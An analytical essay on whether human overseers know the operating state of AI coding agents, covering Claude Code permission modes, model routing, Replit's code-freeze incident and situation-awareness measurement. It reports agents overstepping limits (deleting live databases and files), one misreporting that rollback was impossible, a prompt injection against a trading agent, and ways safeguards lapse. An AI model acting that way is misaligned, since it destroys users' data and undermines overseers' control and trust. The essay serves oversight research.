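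The criterion keeps Raskin's condition that the response to a gesture depends on the state. It replaces his condition about attention with a requirement for evidence, which attention often supplies.

### The cost of finding out what someone expects

Applying a prediction test requires knowing what the overseer expects. Rushby acknowledges that there is no direct way to access an operator's mental model, and Bredereke and Lankenau call extracting one from an individual "notoriously difficult and expensive". People's models change as they learn and forget, and people may say they believe one thing but act on another. The wheelchair check eventually proved that no further mode confusions remained, but the proof applies only to Lankenau and only while his mental model stays the same.

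Rushby's solution is to use a plausible model, drawn from training materials or suggested by specialists. This works well for finding design flaws, because a system that behaves differently from what a sensible model predicts will probably surprise somebody. But it does not establish whether a particular overseer understands what an agent will do.

AI agents make the problem harder. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a workshop paper, points out that agents are opaque, adapt over time, and act across files, applications and the web. In its example, a user who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, which tells version-control software what to leave out, may accidentally send sensitive data to another company. Knowing the permission mode would not correct that belief.

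Such misunderstandings may be common among new users. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports a study in which 31 people thought aloud while using two AI agents. Mismatched mental models were one of the five main barriers found.

The combined criterion takes less work to apply than a full comparison of models, because it requires only the overseer's predictions about a few gestures. An overseer can say what will happen if they leave the agent alone for an hour without having to describe how the whole system works. Sarter and Woods asked pilots similar questions in the simulator. Checking whether a correct prediction was lucky takes more work. One way is to change the state, give the overseer a fair chance to notice, and ask again, because an overseer whose first answer was lucky will probably repeat it.

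The person asking the overseer for a prediction also needs to know the right answer. Rushby's repaired autopilot had seven states, and one of the wheelchair checks covered about 100,000 states. But an AI agent's next action can depend on any text it has read, so nobody can list all its states in advance.

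## What counts as the operating state of an AI system

An AI agent's operating state consists of the facts that determine what it will do next, including how it will respond to its overseer. Raskin's test assumes that a person can attend to the state. That is easy to accept for Caps Lock, which is either on or off and has a light to show which, but an agent's state includes labelled settings, a half-finished task and tendencies such as doing more than the user asked.

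The full state is far too large to attend to. If a model's vocabulary had 100,000 word-pieces, a text only ten pieces long could take 10⁵⁰ forms. But an overseer rarely needs the full state. For a given gesture *g*, two states are equivalent if they produce the same response:

*s*₁ ~ *s*₂ ⇔ *R*(*g*, *s*₁) = *R*(*g*, *s*₂)

The overseer only has to know which group of equivalent states the agent is in. An overseer about to go to lunch may need to know only whether the agent will wait, continue under review or continue unchecked. They can find this out only if the relevant facts are few enough to grasp, the interface displays them, and the display matches what the system will do.

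### Settings

An agent's settings include its permission mode, the tools and credentials it can use, and the versions of the models involved. These settings are finite in number, and Claude Code displays the permission mode at all times. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) also want a display to convey how the system functions in its current mode and what will make it switch to another.

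The label "auto mode on" does not meet that standard. Suppose two sessions have this label, but in one of them the classifier has just blocked two commands in a row. A third block in that session will trigger the fallback to manual approval, while a single block in the other will only make the agent look for another way. Claude Code notifies the user of blocked actions and lists recent ones in a menu, so a diligent overseer could keep count, but the status-bar labels do not include the number.

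The fallback also works differently when nobody is there to answer a prompt. Anthropic wrote in its engineering account of auto mode that the program ends such a run at the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the program does not carry out the blocked action but lets the agent keep working. Someone who learned the earlier rule would wrongly assume that the run had stopped.

Users can add standing rules to a permission mode, such as one that allows every Python command. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, and it restores them when the session leaves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the settings file does not change when this happens. A user who opens the file during auto mode will therefore still see the suspended rules, even though they have no effect.

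The restored rule can cause a worse surprise, because switching to an apparently stricter mode can remove a check. Suppose a user with this Python rule becomes worried about a clean-up script and switches from auto mode to Manual to review it. In auto mode, the classifier would have checked the command. In Manual mode, the restored rule approves it, so the script runs without review even though the mode label is correct. Many users have such rules. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 5% of active command-line users allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python that were almost as broad.

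Some labels cover more than their names suggest. In the mode labelled "accept edits on", the agent can also delete files in the working folder without asking. The label "plan mode on" normally means that the program blocks edits until the user approves a plan. But if the user started a terminal session with the option of bypassing permissions, the same label means only that the agent has been instructed not to edit, and any edit it attempts will run without a prompt.

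Credentials are harder to inspect than modes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases. In one, a coding agent used an access token that a company had obtained for managing its web domains. The token also let the agent delete data, and the agent erased the company's live database and backups in about nine seconds. An overseer who knew the agent's permission mode could still have been wrong about what it could delete.

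### When the vendor changes the settings

Auto mode began as a research preview that users had to turn on. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, but left it optional for Enterprise and API customers. Later versions extended the default to every plan. For a time, two users who had never changed their settings could start in different modes because they had different subscriptions.

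The model used by the classifier that reviews the agent's actions can change too, and the status bar does not show which model is in use. Anthropic tells users to find out by starting a session with a debugging log, having the agent run a test command, and searching the log for the model's name. An overseer is unlikely to do this before each request.

One example is ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service, whose main model changed. Fortune (2025) reported in August that many users of GPT-5 disliked losing control over which model answered them. OpenAI brought back an earlier model, GPT-4o, and said it had fixed faults in routing, the automatic choice of a model for each request.

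The following month, OpenAI began testing another router. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explaining that the service might switch models mid-chat when the conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. Each switch applied to a single message, and ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". The Decoder reported that the switch was apparent only to users who asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes the anger of paying customers who had chosen a different model.

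This was an indirect mode change, triggered by the content of the user's message. Asking which model is active helps only a user who already suspects a switch. The router also chose a model for each message separately, so a neutral question about the model might have gone back to the default one, in which case the answer would not necessarily identify the model that wrote the previous reply.

A complaint on OpenAI's forum, *There's been no official announcement, no consent*, describes a session in which the user had selected GPT-4o but the replies were labelled GPT-5. This is only one user's account, but it illustrates how a menu can show the model the user requested while a label shows a different model that the service used. A user who checked only the menu would not have known that a different model had replied.

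### The task and the Replit code freeze

The state of a task includes the agent's plan, its progress, and its context (the text it can still draw on). It also includes instructions waiting to run and any subagents, which are other agents it starts to do part of the work. Claude Code can display a plan for approval, but much of what an overseer learns about progress comes from the agent's own reports.

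In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-English instructions. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", but the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. His later experience suggests that the freeze was only an instruction, although Fortune (2025) makes it sound like a setting by calling it a protective measure. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes him as concluding that "There is no way to enforce a code freeze" in such applications. He reported that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted this.

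Inattention does not explain this incident, because Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. Raskin's definition doesn't identify the problem either, even though Lemkin was badly wrong about what would happen. If Replit had no state in which a freeze was in force, the agent's response could not depend on that state, so the interface was not modal with respect to it. The typed instruction could itself count as part of the state, since an agent's behaviour depends on the text it receives, but Lemkin was attending to that instruction, so the interface was still not modal.

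The combined criterion gives a better answer. Before the deletion, Lemkin apparently did not expect the agent to change the live database during a freeze, so what happened was not among the results he considered possible. By 20 July, he expected freezes to fail and had evidence that they would.

Wang and colleagues argue that an agent weighs a typed prohibition against other requests, so the agent can still violate it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded to the incident by announcing a planning-only mode and the automatic separation of development and live databases. Both changes turn an instruction into a setting, which the program can enforce and display.

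The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore the database. He tried it and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already said a rollback would reverse database changes. A status bar can take its label directly from the program's settings, but a model generates its answer as text, which may be false. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing this, he would now challenge such a report.

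### Restrictions that disappear

In auto mode, the classifier enforces restrictions that the user types, which gives them more force than Replit's freeze had. For example, "don't push" forbids the agent from sending its changes to the shared copy of the project. The restriction lasts until the user lifts it, and the agent cannot lift it by deciding that a condition has been met.

However, the classifier rereads the restriction from the conversation at each check, and Claude Code does not store it as a rule. The program sometimes shortens a long conversation to make room for new text, a process called compaction. If compaction removes the message that states the restriction, the restriction can be lost.

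Suppose the user writes "don't push" at ten o'clock, the program removes that message when it compacts the conversation at noon, and the agent tries to push at half past twelve. The classifier may now approve the push. The user may be thinking about the restriction at that moment, but their evidence for it is out of date. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a firm guarantee, because deny rules are settings and apply in every permission mode.

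Subagents add another difficulty because the main agent's instruction takes the place of a user's message, so whatever the main agent asks for looks authorised. Claude Code therefore has the classifier check the subagent's task before it starts, its actions while it works, and its report when it finishes. If the final check finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report but adds a warning for the main agent. An overseer who reads only the main agent's summaries depends on that agent to pass the warning on.

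An agent's work in progress can also be invisible to its user. Wang and colleagues classify 38 of their incidents as limited visibility, in which users could not tell what an agent was doing, had done or would do next. One user asked an agent to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until it had removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. In another, an attacker placed instructions in a trading agent's queue, and nobody noticed them until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the account. The databases record only incidents that became public, so these counts do not measure how common such failures are.

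### Tendencies that no indicator reports

Two agents with identical settings and the same task may behave differently because their models have different tendencies. If both lack a password, for example, one may stop while the other searches the computer for it. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it is too eager to help, it misjudges what the action will affect, it follows hostile instructions hidden in something it has read, or it pursues a goal of its own. An overseer who sees only the proposed command often cannot tell which reason applies.

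Raskin allowed the locus of attention to be an idea, so an overseer can attend to an agent's tendency to overstep. But thinking about that tendency doesn't reveal whether the agent will overstep next time. Even if the overseer knows every setting and has read the whole conversation, *R*(*g*, *s*) may be a range of results with different probabilities instead of a single result.

Evidence about those probabilities has to come from tests or from the agent's record. In one incident that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers gradually persuaded it to cut prices to zero, give away stock and buy unsuitable goods, including a live fish, until the business went broke. An overseer who checked a single sale might have missed the problem, because it lay in the accumulated concessions. An agent's record also becomes less useful when the AI vendor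 replaces the model, which may happen without users knowing.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The reasoning a model writes down before acting is one source of such evidence, but OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that it will become a poorer guide as models grow more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

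Jalaeian and colleagues want displays to help people recognise when automation has misinterpreted the situation, even if the automation cannot detect the error. They suggest showing the data it is using alongside the data available, and its current priorities alongside the alternatives. This might help an overseer notice that an agent has mistaken a live database for a test copy. They acknowledge that their recommendations still need empirical testing. Such a display would also show a particular mistake, but not how likely the agent is to make another.

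### One overseer, several agents

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who usually runs three or four Claude Code sessions in parallel and checks on them when he needs to. One agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. Across all use of Claude Code, the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This is Anthropic's account of a satisfied customer, and it does not measure how well Zhou knew what each agent was doing.

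If a person has at most one locus of attention, it can include the state of at most one of these agents when each is doing separate work. Suppose that, for each of the *n* agents, the result of leaving it alone depends on its state. The interface is then modal for at least *n* − 1 of them at every moment. Anyone supervising four agents, however skilled, fails Raskin's test for at least three of them, so the test cannot distinguish a careful overseer from a negligent one.

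The combined criterion lets the overseer rely on memory, but memory goes out of date faster as the number of agents grows. Suppose an overseer visits each agent in turn for two minutes, and each agent's state changes unexpectedly at random, once every ten minutes on average. At the end of a visit, the probability that the overseer's knowledge of all *n* agents is still current is:

*P* = *e*^(−*n*(*n* − 1)/10)

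This gives 82% for two agents, 30% for four and less than 1% for eight. The figures depend entirely on the assumed times, but they show why the difficulty grows faster than the number of agents. Each additional agent adds a state to track and lengthens the wait before the overseer returns to the others. An overseer who correctly expects a change is still aware of the agent's state, so predictable agents are easier to supervise in parallel.

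Sessions can also be in different permission modes. Zhou uses auto mode for his own coding but switches to reviewing each action when the agent's work will go to other teams. An overseer who moves between such sessions has the same problem Van Rossum's colleagues had with each other's keyboards, and could face it several times an hour.

A prompt can bring the overseer's attention back to an agent at the right moment, but several agents may need answers at once, each about a different task. Jalaeian and colleagues warn that people with too many other tasks will be held responsible for automated actions they cannot control. They recommend that people be able to do the work, if necessary, without relying fully on the automation. Overnight runs and parallel sessions are useful partly because they don't follow this recommendation.

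### Where the criterion applies

| Part of the state | Finite? | Displayed? | Accurate? | Can the combined criterion be applied? |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Settings | Yes | Partly, and in several places | Usually, though a label may not reveal its full effect | Yes, by asking what each gesture will do |
| Task | Too large to list | Partly, often through the agent's own reports | Not reliably | Yes, for facts that the program records or enforces |
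| Tendencies | No fixed list | No | No display to check | Only by allowing for a range of behaviour |

To test whether an overseer is aware of the settings, an assessor can ask for a prediction and compare it with the correct answer, which can be worked out from the program's rules. The question should be about a result, such as whether a Python script will run without review, rather than the mode's name. For the task, the same method works for a deny rule or a list of running subagents, but not for a restriction that exists only in the conversation, because nobody can be certain whether the agent will follow it.

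For tendencies, no assessor has a correct answer about the next action. An overseer can still recognize that the system might overstep and act accordingly, for instance by withholding the password to a live database. To be aware of the danger in this sense, Lemkin needed to know that the agent could access the live data and that the only safeguard was an instruction, but he did not need to predict the deletion.

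## How attention and state knowledge are measured

An assessor applying Raskin's test needs evidence of what an overseer was thinking about when a gesture began. The combined criterion requires evidence of what the overseer expected the system to do, and on what grounds. No instrument records thoughts or expectations directly, so researchers infer them from where people look, what they answer, how quickly they act and how their bodies respond.

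Most of these instruments come from studies of pilots, drivers and air traffic controllers. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, which draws on 14 earlier reviews, collects the evidence on how well the instruments work. Few researchers have used them on people supervising AI agents.

### Eye tracking

An eye tracker uses cameras to estimate where a person's gaze falls. Software then identifies fixations, when the gaze rests on one spot, and saccades, when it jumps to another. If an analyst marks a region such as a status bar, the software can measure how often and for how long the person looked at it.

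A gaze record shows that a person's eyes pointed at the label, but not that the person took it in or understood it. We cannot tell from a gaze record whether the nine pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and did nothing failed to take in the label or failed to understand it.

Ten studies recorded gaze and also stopped the task to test what people knew. In four of them, the test scores correlated significantly with at least one eye measurement. This is a lenient standard, because a study that tries many measurements will sometimes find a correlation by chance. *Measuring Situation Awareness* adds that eye tracking captures only perception, the first of Endsley's levels, and that workload and emotion also affect eye movements.

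Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tracked the eyes of 36 people supervising a coding agent. Each person wore smart glasses and completed six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error the automatic checks did not catch. The study produced usable results for 71 silent defects, of which participants fixed 28.

After allowing for task duration, order and repeated measurements, the researchers could not be confident that fixation rate had any connection with fixing the defect. In the pooled data, people moved their eyes less when they fixed it, making 147 fixations a minute compared with 167 when they did not. But the 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations a minute in the task where they succeeded. The pooled difference therefore seems to come from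 differences between people, and an alarm that used it as a threshold would misclassify many of them.

These measurements describe participants' eye movements in general and don't show whether they looked at a particular label. The task was to find errors in code, which doesn't test whether participants knew the agent's state. A study of mode awareness would have to record every look at the permission label and the mode at that moment, and nobody appears to have published one.

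### Freezing the work to ask questions

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests knowledge directly. Researchers freeze a simulation at unpredictable moments, hide the displays, and ask what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. They compare the answers with the facts. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, for example, participants in a flight simulator answered 38 written questions over six freezes. They had to turn to the right to answer, so they could not see the instruments.

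An assessor could test whether an overseer knows a coding agent's state by suspending the session, blanking the screen and asking the overseer whether the next Python script will run without approval. The assessor can then check the answer against the agent's settings.

SAGAT has more supporting evidence than any other instrument here. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared it with a method in which people answer questions while they continue working. SAGAT detected a difference that theory predicted, such as one between experts and novices, in 85.5% of 152 studies. It did so in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. Endsley devised SAGAT, so an independent analysis would be stronger evidence.

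These percentages concern differences between groups or conditions, not the chance that SAGAT is right about one person. A better display can raise the average score of 20 people even if several of them are guessing. In one study of nursing students, SAGAT's internal consistency, a measure of how closely the answers to different questions agree, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Researchers often look for at least 0.7, but a lower figure isn't necessarily a fault, because an overseer can know the permission mode and have no idea which subagents are running.

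Guessing matters more when a question has few possible answers. Suppose a proportion *p* of overseers choose the right mode from *k* options, and those who don't know choose at random. The proportion who knew is then:

*κ* = (*kp* − 1) / (*k* − 1)

If 60% of people choose the correct mode from three options, and those who don't know guess at random, then only 40% knew the answer. In practice, people who guess tend to name the mode they are used to, so the assessor should also change the mode between freezes.

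The timing of the questions also affects the scores. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a military staff exercise in which a questionnaire appeared on each person's screen at two predetermined times every day. People who learn such a timetable can check the relevant facts beforehand, and their scores will then overstate what they know the rest of the time.

No published study appears to freeze an agent session in this way. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, came closer than most by questioning people afterwards. Ten experienced developers used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to add features to a program they had not seen. The researchers recorded their screens, tested the finished code, and graded each developer's explanation against the submitted code. For eight of the ten, the test results and the explanation agreed. Of the other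 two, one passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution, and one passed few but explained it well.

So even a correct result does not prove understanding, but these questions were about the code, not about what the agent would do next. Other recent studies rely on developers' reports of their own habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) observed 19 developers and asked them to draw how they supervise.

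### Asking while the work continues

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the task keeps running and the displays stay visible. The researcher asks one question at a time and records both the answer and how long it took. The person can delay the question until a convenient moment.

SPAM detected the predicted difference in only 64% of studies. It also seems to disturb people more than SAGAT does, although it was meant for work that cannot stop. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload, while none of 11 found that SAGAT harmed performance. However, not every review has found that freezing the task, as SAGAT does, is harmless. People can postpone SPAM's questions until they are less busy, so the answers underrepresent the moments when an overseer is most likely to have lost track of the system's state.

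With the displays visible, a correct answer shows only that the person knew the state or could find it. Response time is supposed to help distinguish the two. If one overseer names the permission mode in one second and another takes five, the slower one may have read it off the status bar, or may have already known it and been finishing a line of code.

Whether this distinction matters depends on whether the agent waits for the overseer before acting. In Manual mode the agent waits at the prompt, so being able to find the mode quickly is usually enough. If the agent can run an irreversible command at once, an overseer who needs five seconds to find out that all checks are off may be too late to stop it.

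### Self-rating

The easiest method is to ask people how aware they are. The best-known questionnaire for this is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). Most studies found no significant correlation between SART scores and tests of what people knew, though a few found moderate correlations. SART scores rise with workload, and people who rate their awareness higher also tend to be more confident. People who have just done well may also rate their awareness highly, even if they succeeded without being aware of the situation.

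Dissanayake and colleagues found the same problem among overseers. Participants left 43 silent defects unresolved, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They saw how their solutions had performed at the end of the first round, but their confidence was no better calibrated in the second.

A better indicator was participants' rating of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, which averaged 4.14 when they fixed the silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. People who generally gave high ratings were not more thorough than others. But the 16 participants who fixed one defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher on average for the one they fixed. An overseer's report of having checked less carefully than usual is therefore somewhat informative, but it can't be compared with other people's reports.

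Neither rating could reveal a misunderstanding of the system. An overseer who wrongly believes that auto mode checks every edit will sincerely rate their own awareness as high, because they don't know they are mistaken.

### Response times and bodily signals

People who know the state should resume work faster after an interruption, as the vi users with the foot pedal did. In driving studies, researchers time how long a driver takes to look back at the road, grasp the wheel and begin to steer. But tiredness, practice and driving skill also affect these times, so a slow response does not prove that the driver was wrong about the mode.

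Task performance in general is also an imperfect measure of awareness. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between the two.

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, time on task was one of the clearest signals of whether participants caught the silent defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of this gap must come from the extra work of repairing the code, so it doesn't show that five more minutes would have revealed the defect. Participants also spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. Counting every pause in a log as inattention would therefore misclassify many careful overseers.

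Heart rate and brain activity are harder to interpret. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, examined how such signals relate to direct tests of awareness. Two out of three studies reported in *Measuring Situation Awareness* found a higher average heart rate in people with higher SAGAT scores. All three studies of electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, found a correlation with tests of knowledge. Three studies is a small number, and stress and workload also change these signals.

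The evidence so far on physiological measures for people overseeing agents is negative. The pulse sensor in the smart glasses was too noisy to use. Heart and breathing data from a watch did not distinguish fixed defects from missed ones, or even correct code from faulty code. Arousal fell as the session went on, probably because people were settling in.

### Mode awareness in automated driving

Research on driving has gone furthest in measuring mode awareness itself. In Level 2 automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. In Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over. Some cars offer both levels, so the driver must know which is active to judge whether it is safe to look away. An overseer who moves between permission modes has a similar problem.

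In *Test and Evaluation Methods for Human–Machine Interfaces of Automated Vehicles*, Kurpiers and colleagues (2020) divide mode awareness into knowledge and behaviour and propose a simulator test for both. The driver takes a written test on what each system can do and then drives manually, in Level 2, in Level 3, and in Level 2 again. Each automated drive lasts about 8 to 10 minutes. At the end, the car fails without warning and goes straight on where the road curves. The driver then takes a second written test.

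During the drives, an eye tracker measures the attention ratio:

attention ratio = time spent looking at a region ÷ total time in that phase

Kurpiers and colleagues report that Feldhütter and colleagues found drivers watched the road less in Level 2 than when driving manually, and less in Level 2 after a Level 3 drive than before it. Drivers in Level 2 should watch the road as much as in manual driving, whether or not they have just driven in Level 3.

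| Phase | Share of time looking at the centre of the road |
| :-- | :-- |
| Manual | 89% |
| Level 2, first drive | 51% |
| Level 2, after Level 3 | 18% |

When the car failed, only 16% of drivers intervened before it began to leave the road, and 29% intervened only after it had left completely.

Kurpiers and colleagues call this drop in looking at the road a characteristic deficit in mode awareness, but more than half of it came before the Level 3 drive. Drivers already looked at the road much less in the first Level 2 drive, when they had not just come from a mode that allowed them to look away. Trust in the car and confusion about the mode explain that first drop equally well. Confusion is a better explanation for the second drop, after the Level 3 drive, although fatigue may have contributed.

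Boos, Feldhütter and colleagues (2020), in *Mode Errors and Intentional Violations in Visual Monitoring*, separated the two explanations by interviewing 30 drivers after an hour in a simulator. Monitoring declined substantially in Level 2 and kept declining as the car continued to work reliably. Yet more than half of the drivers knew that they were in Level 2 and that they had to monitor it. An assessor who saw the drivers looking away on camera and inferred mode confusion would have been wrong about most of them.

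It is also unsafe to infer from correct behavior that a driver knows the current mode. Plum and Shi (2025) point out in *Raising Awareness for Confusion* that a driver who is wrong about the mode can still behave correctly by chance or because the interface nudges them to. Plum and Shi know of no established standard for measuring mode awareness.

*Engagement in Non-Driving Related Tasks as a Non-Intrusive Measure for Mode Awareness* (Forster, Geisel and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which 49 drivers could play a tablet game, finding the largest circle, whenever they felt safe. In the first 20 seconds after switching from manual driving to Level 3, drivers tapped the screen an average of 0.39 times in the first block of trials and 1.57 times in the fifth. After switching from manual to Level 2, the averages were 0.06 and 0.47.

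Drivers evidently treated the two levels differently, as they should have. But in Level 2, the car prompted them to put their hands back on the wheel after 15 seconds off it, so some may have followed the prompt without knowing which level was active. Drivers also used the game more in Level 2 as they gained practice. If every tap on the game in Level 2 counted as evidence against awareness, drivers would seem to have become less aware as they got to know the system.

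Carmakers use some of the same signals to intervene during real journeys. *Adaptive automation* describes an early example, Cadillac's Super Cruise, which tracked the driver's head and warned drivers when they needed to pay more attention. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that urging drivers to pay attention is not enough, because a drive can turn fatal within seconds and people learn to stop watching when automation is reliable.

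A monitoring camera can bring a driver's eyes back to the road, but it cannot correct a false belief about what the car will do. In Victor's experiment, for example, one driver believed the car would steer around the garbage bag. The equivalent for an agent would be a program that checks whether the overseer is facing the screen. It could detect that the overseer had left, but not whether they expected the agent to wait.

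### When the question changes the answer

When an assessor asks an overseer which permission mode is on, the overseer starts thinking about the mode, even if they weren't before. Raskin's example of the last letter of your first name works the same way, since you weren't thinking about it until somebody mentioned it.

Asking about the state at time *q* directs the overseer's attention to it, so *A*(*u*, *t*) is true just after *q*, whether or not it was true just before. The answer can show what the overseer knows, but not whether the state was their locus of attention before the question. SAGAT hides the displays, which stops people from looking up the answer, but the question still directs their attention to the state.

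A question can also make overseers seem better prepared than they were, by reminding them of knowledge they would not have used otherwise. Three of the pilots in the Boeing 737 simulator remembered the autothrottle only when the researchers asked about it.

The effect may last, since Kurpiers and colleagues warn that repeated interviews can change a driver's mental model, because reproducing information improves a person's knowledge of it. Their own study has this weakness, as it begins with a written test on the modes. An overseer who has been asked once about the permission label has a reason to keep checking it for the rest of the session.

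An assessor can avoid this problem by asking about the overseer's thoughts without mentioning the state. Just as the overseer presses Enter, the assessor blanks the screen and asks, "What were you thinking about?" If the overseer says they were wondering whether the agent would stop for approval, that is good evidence that they were attending to the state. Mentioning only the bug is weaker evidence that they weren't, because people quickly forget what they were thinking and leave things out of their answers. The question also becomes less useful when repeated, because people start monitoring their thoughts in case they are asked again.

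Researchers can avoid repetition by asking each person only once, as in the experiments on inattentional blindness. With enough people, they can estimate how often overseers in general attend to the state. They learn little about any particular overseer, who may have been attending when asked but not a moment later.

Having people think aloud avoids the need for questions. Kurpiers and colleagues note that a running commentary needs no list of expected problems and doesn't rely on later memory, but the instruction to put thoughts into words may change them and interfere with the task. The recording from *Manawanui*'s bridge avoids this problem because the crew were talking to each other, not to a researcher. An overseer working alone can talk only to the agent, and their messages may mention the mode but will leave out most of what they think.

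Researchers can also measure how much a question changes people's attention by asking it to a random half of them and comparing how often each half looks at the label afterwards. The 11 studies that found no harm from SAGAT do not settle this, because they tested for effects on performance, and a question could draw attention to a mode without making anyone's work worse.

The combined criterion is less vulnerable because it doesn't require the overseer to be thinking about the state already. An assessor can reasonably ask what the overseer expects, though this method will still overestimate awareness in people who can recall the mode when asked but not when they need it.

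### The chance that a change is still unseen

Gaze records can be better evidence that an overseer doesn't know the system's state than that they do. If the label is the only sign of a change and the overseer has not looked at it since, they can't have learned about the change from the display.

Suppose an overseer looks at the permission label at random moments, on average once every five minutes, and the mode changes without any notice. The probability that the change is still unseen after *s* minutes is:

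*P*(unseen) = *e*^(−*s*/5)

After one minute, this is *e*^(−0.2), or about 82%. The calculation assumes that the rate of checking is constant, that each check is independent of the others and of the change, that one look is always enough to register the new mode, and that the mode does not change back.

The table compares this overseer with one who checks exactly every five minutes, assuming the change comes at a random point between checks. In the last column, the overseer again checks at random times but takes in the label only half the time.

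| Minutes since the change | Random checks | Regular checks | Random checks, half of them effective |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 1 | 82% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 55% | 40% | 74% |
| 5 | 37% | 0% | 61% |
| 10 | 14% | 0% | 37% |
| 15 | 5% | 0% | 22% |

Checking at regular intervals rather than at random makes little difference in the first minute, but it limits how long a change can go unseen. With random checks, one change in 20 is still unseen after 15 minutes, even if every check succeeds.

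The formula suits an overseer who is leaving an agent alone, but not one who looks at the label before every approval, because those checks come when the overseer needs them. It also leaves out changes that the overseer correctly expects.

### What each instrument can certify

| Instrument | Looking | Attending | Knowing |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Eye tracking | Yes, within the tracker's accuracy | Suggestive only | No, but it can show that a person has not looked since a change |
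| Driver-monitoring camera | Roughly, from the head or eyes | No | No |
| SAGAT | No | No | Yes, for the facts in the question, after allowing for guesses |
| SPAM | No | No | Only that the person knew the answer or could find it |
| Self-rating | No | Weak evidence, compared with the person's usual ratings | No, mostly confidence |
| Response and resume times | No | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
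| Heart and brain signals | No | No reliable marker | Early evidence for EEG only |
| Open question about thoughts | No | The best evidence available, but only a few times per person | No |

An assessor can come close to the combined criterion by using two of these methods together. A freeze followed by the question "What will happen if you leave now?" tests whether the overseer's expectations are correct and specific enough to act on. A record of gaze and mode changes then shows whether the overseer looked at the label after the last change, which helps to establish whether those expectations rest on current evidence. If the overseer didn't look, the assessor can ask how they knew.

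## What approval records and planted tests show about overseers

Every permission prompt an overseer answers leaves a recorded yes or no, so companies have far more data on overseers' approvals than on their thoughts or expectations. Companies can also run a planted test, in which they insert a known danger into the work to see whether the overseer catches it. Raskin's argument about confirmation boxes is a reason to doubt that a record full of approvals means much.

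### Why a confirmation stops protecting

The first rule in Raskin's one-page summary of design principles is that an interface should be habituating, because someone who operates it by habit can give all their attention to the task, as he explains in *Usability issues for a humane interface*. But a confirmation box protects people only if they stop and think each time it appears. Salon's *Undo me!* (2000) reports his conclusion that after seeing a few such boxes, people click "OK" from habit even when they should click "Cancel". The box then fails to prevent their mistakes, and it also wastes time whenever they intended the action.

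The article's writer had just lost the minutes of a meeting in this way. A colleague asked for a copy, and the writer meant to choose "Beam Memo" on a handheld computer but chose "Delete Memo". A confirmation box appeared. The writer was thinking about beaming the memo, misread the box as being about that, and clicked "OK".

In *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, published in A List Apart, Aza Raskin, Jef's son and also an interface designer, describes how the habit forms. People learn to close a document and click "Okay" as one continuous gesture. His father's definition depends on the user's locus of attention when a gesture begins. If the gesture begins before the warning box appears, the box's contents cannot be the user's locus of attention at that moment. An agent's prompts are harder to anticipate because they depend on what the agent tries to do, but an overseer can still learn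 to press Enter whenever one appears.

More generally, the University of Waterloo notes state that a confirmation that always gets the same response soon becomes useless. According to the Brown University notes, a prompt that changed slightly each time would prevent habitual responses but would also distract and annoy people. Raskin's remedy was to carry out the action and let the user undo it.

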